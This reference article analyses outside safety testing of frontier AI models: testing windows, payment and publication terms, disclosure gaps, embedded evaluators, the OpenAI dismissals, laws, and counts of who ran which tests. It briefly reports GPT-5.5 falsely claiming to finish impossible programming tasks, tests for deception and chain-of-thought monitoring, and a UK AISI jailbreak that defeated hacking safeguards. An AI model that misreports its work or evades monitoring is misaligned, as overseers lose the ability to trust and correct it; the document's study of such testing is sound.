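All rows but the last come from a list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, checked only parts of it, and asks readers to consult the originals. Other evidence supports several rows. SecureBio gives the same dates for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest window for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and Charnock and colleagues also found that the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Opus 4.6 are supported only by the list's quotations, so they should be checked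 against the system cards before anyone relies on them. The list also credits a sentence about Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al." that appears word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues, which suggests that the attribution is wrong.

Apollo had little time to test Opus 4.6 before its release. It received a first version on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo's name still appears in the system card, so counting the outside testers named in a card can overstate how many reached a conclusion.

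Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a protected system on the second day has shown that it can, but if it fails for four days, the tester may not have found the right approach.

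Developers have some reasons to keep testing periods short. Staff have to supervise the testers, a longer test may delay a release, and a model can change so much in 20 business days that the early results no longer apply. But a developer can solve the last problem by giving testers each new version when it is ready, as OpenAI has done for some. The commercial pressure is harder to remove. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI abilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

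The longest testing window on record is for Grok 4. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, for the previous edition of the institute's index, that an outside tester had more than five weeks with the model. xAI didn't name the tester, so outsiders can't ask the tester to confirm this. Google DeepMind, which also left its testers unnamed in that edition, reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did name its testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the longest window any of them had was two to three weeks.

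A developer's own staff may use a model widely before its public release, so it also matters whether outside testers finish before that internal use begins. OpenAI said outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after it had become broadly available inside the company. Meta said outside testers finished testing Muse Spark before it became broadly available internally. If the concern is that a model might sabotage its developer's research, a test that ends after staff have started using the model is too late to prevent the first harm.

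### Money and publication

The Future of Life Institute's index also gives the terms on which outsiders tested four American models:

| Developer and model | Payment | Tester's own report | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Offered to all testers; some decline | Allowed; OpenAI must approve findings from before release | OpenAI has the final say |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind pays testers for their time | None mentioned | Google DeepMind writes a summary and has the final say |
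| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not specified | Allowed after Anthropic's review | Anthropic writes a summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not specified | Not specified | Meta summarises at least Apollo's findings |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that payment never depends on the result, but a tester who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid offending the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

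In its answers, OpenAI named CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It did not include Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular in either group, although it says that none of the six has ties to its governance. The answers don't show how much OpenAI pays any of them or what share of their income it provides.

METR comes closest to financial independence. It takes no payment from AI companies or their employees for its evaluations, and it accepted none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026 it announced $71 million in commitments from donors, far more than its total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though commitments are not directly comparable with money received.

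METR still depends on developers in other ways. OpenAI gives its testers free use of its models and doesn't regard this as a financial incentive. METR, however, said in a disclosure quoted by NPR that free computing and access to unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. If so, it is more realistic to ask testers to disclose their ties than to ask them to have none.

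Outside testers' freedom to publish depends as much on when they test as on which company's model they test, because OpenAI requires approval only for findings from tests done before a release. OpenAI shows testers any summary of their work planned for a system card so that they can correct errors, but it decides the final wording. A tester that disagrees has to say so in its own report. Google DeepMind mentioned no reports by testers, so readers may have only the company's account of what outsiders found in Gemini.

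A review for confidential material can remove the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. After Anthropic cut material from METR's October 2026 assessment, the conclusion was still METR's, but readers had less evidence to check it against.

The Chinese company Z.ai reported the most generous publication terms in the institute's survey. For the previous edition, it said that CAICT could test GLM-4.6 without query limits and publish without the company's approval after release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 for dangerous abilities before release.

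### What the reports leave out

Many reports omit information needed to grade a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and scored how fully each report covered nine topics on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes payment and conflicts of interest.

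| What a report might disclose | Reports that did, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Testers' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing or time | 7 |
| Peer review or another quality check before publication | 4 |
| Selection of testers, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| When the findings expire | 0 |

Only three reports said anything about selection, conflicts or contracts, and they came from two developers, Google and Cohere. Even these mostly described people hired to provide human scores for comparison. All seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo, UK AISI and its American counterpart) scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that a tester had a conflict. But being outsiders did not make these organisations more open about their own position.

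Practice has improved since then. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard for disclosing testers' working conditions and conflicts of interest, and several organisations have adopted it. SecureBio disclosed under this standard that it had only a short time with Astra.

Outsiders can check a developer's own tests as well as run new ones. The Future of Life Institute looked for developers that had commissioned independent experts to verify their internal dangerous-capability tests and judge how they had interpreted the results. It found no mention of such a review for the latest flagship model of any of the nine companies it examined, so readers had no outside confirmation that those tests were run and interpreted correctly. This doesn't prove that no reviews took place. By then, METR had reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports, and outside experts had reviewed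 OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

### Two tests graded

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra and METR's test of GPT-5 both took place before release, with OpenAI's agreement.

| | SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra | METR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Fair: queries to a pre-release version | Fair: queries, with the model's reasoning visible |
| Time | Weak: four business days | Fair: three weeks |
| Money | Fair at best: OpenAI does not list SecureBio among testers without financial ties | Strong: no payment from OpenAI |
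| Publication | Fair: own report, after a check for confidential material | Fair: own report, after OpenAI's review |

SecureBio's virology score was close to OpenAI's own, so its weak grade for time matters less for that score than for anything SecureBio may have missed. It had reduced the scope of its assessment, so its report is much weaker evidence about abilities that would take weeks of testing to reveal.

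METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, about 16 business days later. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until then, it had the model for almost exactly the 20 business days in the EU code, though METR reports only three weeks of work.

These grades measure only the tester's independence from the developer. CAISI's test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 would get strong grades on all four points, because CAISI needed nothing from the developer once the weights were public. But the grades don't measure whether the tester has its own stake in the result, as CAISI does when it compares Chinese models with American ones.

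### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's and stay for longer than one release. In principle, this would solve the time problem and much of the access problem.

Anthropic's first arrangement gives the evaluators less financial independence. They come from Faculty, now part of Accenture, and CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to large firms. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. Faculty also helped Anthropic write biology tests for an earlier model, so its staff could end up judging methods their colleagues helped design.

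Anthropic has acknowledged part of the difficulty. It said it was funding Accenture because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also said that no standards yet covered what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It was talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own money. A pilot paid for by METR would get a better grade for funding than Accenture's work, even if both teams had the same access.

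Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, in which the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain what they are looking at. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what employees may tell outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, reports that two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

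Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

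OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, adds that an internal investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company believed the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

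The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI's statement did not describe the breach, and the main evidence for what the company told the researchers is their own testimony. thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that belief reflects the company's reputation and doesn't establish what happened.

The effect on outside testing could be similar under either account. Employees who don't know which conversations might get them fired will probably say less to evaluators, and evaluators often learn from employees what to ask for. Written rules on what employees may share would protect both them and the company's secrets.

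The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, would announce details within weeks, and remained committed to embedding them. Outside testing at the company continued, and SecureBio had much more time to test GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn than it had for GPT-6 Astra. But these were tests of models, and they don't show how much access OpenAI will give evaluators to its internal systems.

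### What the rules require

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, unless the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one or the company can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. They also may not store or analyse a tester's questions and the model's answers without permission, which protects private tests from ending up in training data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered not to retain this material if a tester asked and it was technically feasible. Google DeepMind said it kept none.

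The exceptions give companies considerable leeway. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so a developer may have real difficulty finding one that is available when needed.

Legislation in California, New York and Illinois requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and, according to the institute's summary, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they come under the law if that is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the outcome. Whether a consulting contract like Accenture's would count as a financial interest depends on the wording of the law.

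Illinois also requires developers to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they have published under the law. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest and how the auditor handled them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. On the four-point scale, an auditor working under these rules would get fair grades for money and publication, because the developer still pays the auditor and removes confidential material from the published report.

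*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter safeguards: standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if governments required audits, but several of the proposals would also restrict them.

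In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside evaluation. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also provide for verification organisations. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes such organisations and helped draft the federal bill. He argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may start to approve whatever they are shown.

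In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law, including those about its safety framework, rather than testing a model. If those obligations resemble California's, an auditor could find a developer fully compliant even though no outsider had tested its latest model.

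## Working out what share of the evidence comes from developers

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a large count of who evaluates AI models for social harms. It does not cover weapons, hacking or autonomy. The researchers compared 186 developer reports, published when a model was released, with 248 sources that appeared later. They scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and content moderators' working conditions. A score of 0 meant the subject was not evaluated, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant results with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to make sense of the results.

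Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They included a developer's release report whether or not it covered a given subject, but they found outside studies mainly by searching for the subject, which would rarely turn up studies that didn't cover it.

The same data give a rough estimate of developers' share of the documents. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the 248 later sources, and developers alone produced 17. The other 20 came from developers who reported results for other companies' models as well as their own. Adding the 186 release reports brings the total from developers alone to 203 of 434 documents, or 47%. That percentage is this reference's own calculation. It is a share of documents rather than tests, because a document can report one test or dozens.

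Reuel and colleagues also looked at reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research wrote in cooperation with developers, but excluded them because they cover subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. The study's count therefore can't show who tests whether a model could help with a weapon.

They found that developers have been reporting less over time on bias and environmental costs. When developers publish less, their share of the evidence falls even if outsiders do no more work, so a falling share can mean that the public knows less.

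For dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a better place to start. It lists the tests that nine companies reported for their flagship models, but doesn't give the share of those tests that the companies ran. Apart from Reuel and colleagues' figures, all the counts and percentages of tests below are this reference's own.

### Rules for the count

Two careful people could count the same system card and get different answers, so the rules have to come first.

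- One test on one model counts as one. In a system card, that means one entry: either a set of tasks that the developer ran and reported under its own heading, or everything that one outside body did on one subject.
- The count covers biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research and misalignment. It leaves out tests of ordinary product safety and of safeguards.
- It uses only the developer's system card at first, in one fixed version. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 card 23 April 2026, and OpenAI added information about safeguards the next day. For newer models the evidence may also be in several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.
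- A test that one body runs on several versions or settings of a model counts once. If two bodies run the same test, it counts twice, because the second run checks the first.
- The body that put the model through the test gets the credit for running it. If a developer hires experts to question its model, the developer ran that test.
- Bug bounties don't count. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions with a single jailbreak. The programme opened on the day OpenAI published the card, so the card had no result to report.

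Let D be the number of tests that the developer ran and O the number that outsiders ran. Then

developer-run share = D / (D + O)

Let A be the number of developer-run tests that outsiders wrote, wholly or partly. Then

outside-authored share = (A + O) / (D + O)

The second formula assumes that outsiders write the tests they run. They usually do, but a government institute can license questions from a nonprofit or use a public benchmark.

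The two shares can add up to more than 100%. When OpenAI runs SecureBio's virology questions, the test counts towards both shares, because a developer ran it and outsiders wrote it.

### The count for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has 24 entries that fit these rules. OpenAI ran 18 of them, or 75%.

| Subject | Run by OpenAI | Run by outsiders | Developer-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
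| Biology and chemistry | 7 | 2 (SecureBio, CAISI) | 78% |
| Hacking | 4 | 3 (Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI) | 57% |
| AI research | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Misalignment | 3 | 1 (Apollo Research) | 75% |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 75% |

In biology, OpenAI ran the four tests of laboratory skill that it later used for GPT-6 Astra. It also ran a set of biochemistry questions and tests of picking which of five proteins binds to a target and of designing DNA. In hacking, it used competition puzzles, CVE-Bench, 15 simulated networks, and an internal test called VulnLMP, in which the model can spend days looking for flaws in widely used software.

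OpenAI tested the model's ability to do AI research with MLE-bench and three private tests. In one of them, the model had to debug 41 faults from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

In two of its misalignment tests, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations and internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 produce the next step, and looked for deception or other misbehaviour. The remaining entry covers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could be used to determine from this reasoning what the model was doing, and whether the model could control how it reasoned when told to. Counting these as two tests instead of one would make the total 19 of 25, or 76%.

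The AI research row deserves the most attention. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" level for AI self-improvement, and the card contains no outside test of that ability. The Future of Life Institute lists METR among OpenAI's outside testers but notes that METR's work on AI research was not directly for GPT-5.5, so the one-model rule excludes it. Including it would lower the overall share to 72%.

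Hacking gets the most outside testing. Three outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 separately, and all found it better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier models. Readers therefore have much stronger grounds to believe OpenAI's claims about hacking than its claims about AI research, but the overall figure of 75% doesn't show this difference.

### How many of those tests outsiders wrote

The share of GPT-5.5's tests that outsiders wrote depends on how much they must contribute to a test to count as its authors. OpenAI took over some tests almost unchanged, adapted some, and built some from material made for a different purpose.

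| What counts as outside authorship | Developer-run tests that qualify | Outside-authored share |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders wrote the whole test | Virology questions, CVE-Bench | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Outsiders also wrote part of it, or wrote a test that it adapts | The above, plus ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge, DNA design | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Outsiders supplied any of the raw material | The above, plus hacking puzzles, MLE-bench, TroubleshootingBench, chain of thought | 15 of 24 (63%) |

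The middle definition seems most useful. FutureHouse wrote the ProtocolQA problems, though OpenAI changed the answer format, and Gryphon Scientific helped write the tacit knowledge questions. For the DNA test, OpenAI took its 11 targets from Nucleobench, a published benchmark, and compared the model with a freely available design program.

The widest definition is too broad. The hacking puzzles and the MLE-bench competitions came from contests for people, and OpenAI decided which of them to test a model with. The chain-of-thought entry borrows questions from several AI benchmarks, but the people who wrote those questions had no say in part of what OpenAI scored, such as whether the model could reason only in lowercase letters.

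OpenAI can change a test even when outsiders wrote all of it. The company ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks because it had trouble adapting the other six to its systems. It also chose the harder of two settings, in which the model gets no description of the flaw. It is fair to count CVE-Bench as written by outsiders, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score on it isn't directly comparable to someone else's score on all 40 tasks.

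On the middle definition, outsiders ran a quarter of the 24 tests and wrote all or part of nearly half. OpenAI both wrote and graded 13 of them.

### Other models

xAI's card for Grok 4.1 shows how far apart the two shares can be. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the card reports nine tests: five on biology and chemistry, two on hacking and two on misalignment. It reports no tests of AI research ability and doesn't mention any outside tester. xAI therefore ran all nine.

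But outsiders wrote most of the tests xAI ran. The institute names the virology test, Cybench, MASK and two parts of WMDP, so at least five of the nine tests (56%) came from outsiders. Three more, on scientific papers, cloning and chemistry, resemble parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. If they came from there, outsiders wrote eight of the nine (89%). xAI relied on outside authors more than OpenAI did but reported no outside runs, so readers have good reason to trust the questions but must rely on xAI's own report for the scores.

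The index has enough detail for rough counts on two more models, using the middle definition of authorship:

| Model | Run by developer | Run by outsiders | Developer-run share | Outside-authored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 4 | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 6 | 75% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 2 | 86% | At least 57% |
| Grok 4.1 | 9 | 0 | 100% | At least 56% |

For every model except GPT-5.5, these counts come from the institute's summaries, which sometimes merge several tests into one line. The counts are also small, so one more outside test of Claude Opus 4.7 would have lowered Anthropic's share from 86% to 80%.

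Anthropic's evidence on AI research was the hardest to classify. It included a combined index of benchmark scores and a group of research tasks, which count as two tests. It also included staff surveys, a review of the model's mistakes, and the judgement of the company's responsible scaling officer. These can be good evidence, but they don't count as tests because they didn't come from giving the model a set of tasks. Counting every item as a test would raise Anthropic's share to 16 of 18, or 89%. UK AISI did all the outside testing of Opus 4.7 that the institute lists, one test on hacking and one on misalignment.

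Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest developer-run share in the table, but its outside tests are the least informative to the public. The outside testers covered all four subjects, but readers have only Google DeepMind's summaries of what they found. The institute filled gaps in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card with Google's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so some of these tests may concern the older model. The laboratory trial with novices that Google cites clearly does not belong in the count, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

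Meta's Muse Spark isn't in the table. The index mostly groups Meta's tests under broad headings such as "agentic scientific capabilities", so counting headings would not give a share of tests.

The institute found no dangerous-capability tests of DeepSeek V4 from DeepSeek itself, while CAISI and UK AISI both tested the Pro version for hacking. DeepSeek's share of the published tests is therefore 0%, although it disclosed far less than OpenAI did. A low developer-run share is reassuring only if the developer has also published its own results, so it is better to give the number of outside tests along with the percentage.

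Outside testing of OpenAI's models for misalignment seems to have increased after GPT-5.5. The contents list of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has at least three outside entries on misalignment, two by UK AISI and one by Apollo, compared with one for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI ran three misalignment tests itself, as it did for GPT-5.5, its share would have fallen from 75% to 50%. METR's separate report on GPT-5.6 Sol would also add an outside assessment of AI research ability, which GPT-5.5 did not have.

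### How the share moves with what is counted

The rule about entries tends to raise the developer-run share, because OpenAI gives each of its own tests a heading but puts all of an outside body's work on a subject under one. Apollo's one entry, for example, covers at least five sets of tasks. In one of them, GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The count above gives all of Apollo's work the same weight as OpenAI's biochemistry questions.

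Another approach is to count every set of tasks the card describes, whoever ran it. SecureBio then has four: its knowledge tests, ABC-Bench, another computer-based test called ABLE, and open-ended questioning by its staff. CAISI has one in biology and three in hacking, Irregular and UK AISI have two each, and Apollo has five. That makes 17 outside tests instead of six. OpenAI's total rises only to 19, because the chain-of-thought entry splits in two.

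| Subject | Developer-run, by entry | Developer-run, by set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Hacking | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| AI research | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Misalignment | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Total | 18 of 24 (75%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |

The 53% figure is probably closer to OpenAI's share of the testing, since it counts OpenAI's tests and outsiders' tests the same way, but it is harder to reproduce. SecureBio's knowledge tests count as one set here because the card doesn't name them separately, and someone with SecureBio's own report could split them further. On either count, outsiders ran none of the tests of AI research ability.

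OpenAI's share rises when more subjects are counted. The same card has 11 more entries on subjects such as disallowed content, health advice, bias and made-up facts, and OpenAI ran all of them. Including them brings its share to 29 of 35 entries, or 83%. A headline that OpenAI ran "more than four-fifths of its safety tests" would therefore be defensible, but it would combine tests for dangerous capabilities with tests of whether the model asks before making a payment.

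Adding the three tests of hacking safeguards barely changes developers' share, which becomes 20 of 27, or 74%. OpenAI ran two of the three, including campaigns in which outside experts tried to get past the safeguards, and UK AISI ran the other.

Outsiders also publish their own reports, but several of those on GPT-5.5 cover work the card already mentions. For example, UK AISI's post on hacking and SecureBio's report both describe tests from before the release, so under the rule on repeats they add nothing to the count.

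A developer's account of an outside test can differ from the tester's own. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company once in ten attempts, while UK AISI's post, published about a week later, gives two in ten. On expert-level hacking tasks, the card gives a score of 66.7% (±15.9 points) and the post gives 71.4%. UK AISI may have tested a later version or run the tests again. The gap between the hacking scores is well within the margin of error, but anyone quoting one of these figures should say which document it comes from.

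Two sets of outside runs add to the count. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench and a set of competition puzzles to compare it with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Developers account for 18 of 26 entries (69%) if each body's work counts as one entry, and 19 of 39 (49%) if each set of tasks does. CAISI's puzzles may be the same ones it used before the release, in which case the share by set of tasks is exactly half.

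| What the count for GPT-5.5 includes | Developer-run tests | All tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety entries in the card except tests of safeguards | 29 | 35 | 83% |
| Entries on the four subjects | 18 | 24 | 75% |
| Entries on the four subjects and hacking safeguards | 20 | 27 | 74% |
| Entries on the four subjects, plus outsiders' later runs | 18 | 26 | 69% |
| Sets of tasks on the four subjects | 19 | 36 | 53% |
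| Sets of tasks on the four subjects, plus outsiders' later runs | 19 | 39 | 49% |

The share for this one model therefore ranges from 49% to 83%, even though nobody disputes who ran each test. Outsiders may have published other results on GPT-5.5, and each would lower the figures that include later runs. The share also falls over time, because a system card changes little while outsiders keep testing the public model. A percentage is meaningful only with a date and a unit, as in "OpenAI ran 18 of the 24 tests of dangerous capabilities and misalignment that it listed in its card of 23 April 2026."

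### What no count captures

Unpublished tests are missing from all these figures. CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had announced only a few of them. Suppose outsiders ran u further tests of GPT-5.5 that nobody has published. By entry, OpenAI's share would then be

18 / (24 + u)

This share drops below half once u reaches 13. But OpenAI surely has unpublished tests too, and if there are v of them, the share becomes (18 + v) / (24 + u + v). With 13 unpublished tests on each side, it would be 31 of 50, or 62%. Nobody outside the organisations involved knows either number, so the published share can't be used to estimate the true one.

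Counting also gives every test the same weight. OpenAI's biochemistry test compares a new model with the previous one, and the company had decided in advance to investigate further only if the score jumped by 30%. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%. A test so unlikely to prompt an investigation is much less informative than VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 kept searching for flaws over several days.

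Some tests turn out to be faulty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on OpenAI's protein-binding test, lower than its predecessor's 3.46%. OpenAI later retired the test, partly because a variable's name gave away a clue, but it still counts as one of the 18.

The 24 don't include the most worrying outside finding about GPT-5.5, because it concerns safeguards. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got the model to respond to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, even when the model was working as an agent. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response. UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. This result matters more than most of the benchmarks for judging whether criminals could misuse GPT-5.5.

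A count or percentage of outside tests doesn't measure how independent or thorough they were. CAISI's biology work on GPT-5.5 is one entry, although it takes up only two short paragraphs in the card and includes no scores. SecureBio's work is also one entry, although its staff had eight days with the model and published a detailed report. Grading each test on access, time, money and publication shows these differences.

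Above all, the share doesn't show which results decided the release. Outsiders ran three of the seven hacking entries for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI kept the model below its "Critical" level for hacking mainly because the model had failed to produce a complete working attack on well-protected software, and that evidence came from VulnLMP, which OpenAI wrote and ran itself.

The same holds for biology in the newer card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran all eight (100%) of the tests it used to decide whether the model was "High" or "Critical". SecureBio's separate run supports the virology score, but readers depend on OpenAI for the other seven results.
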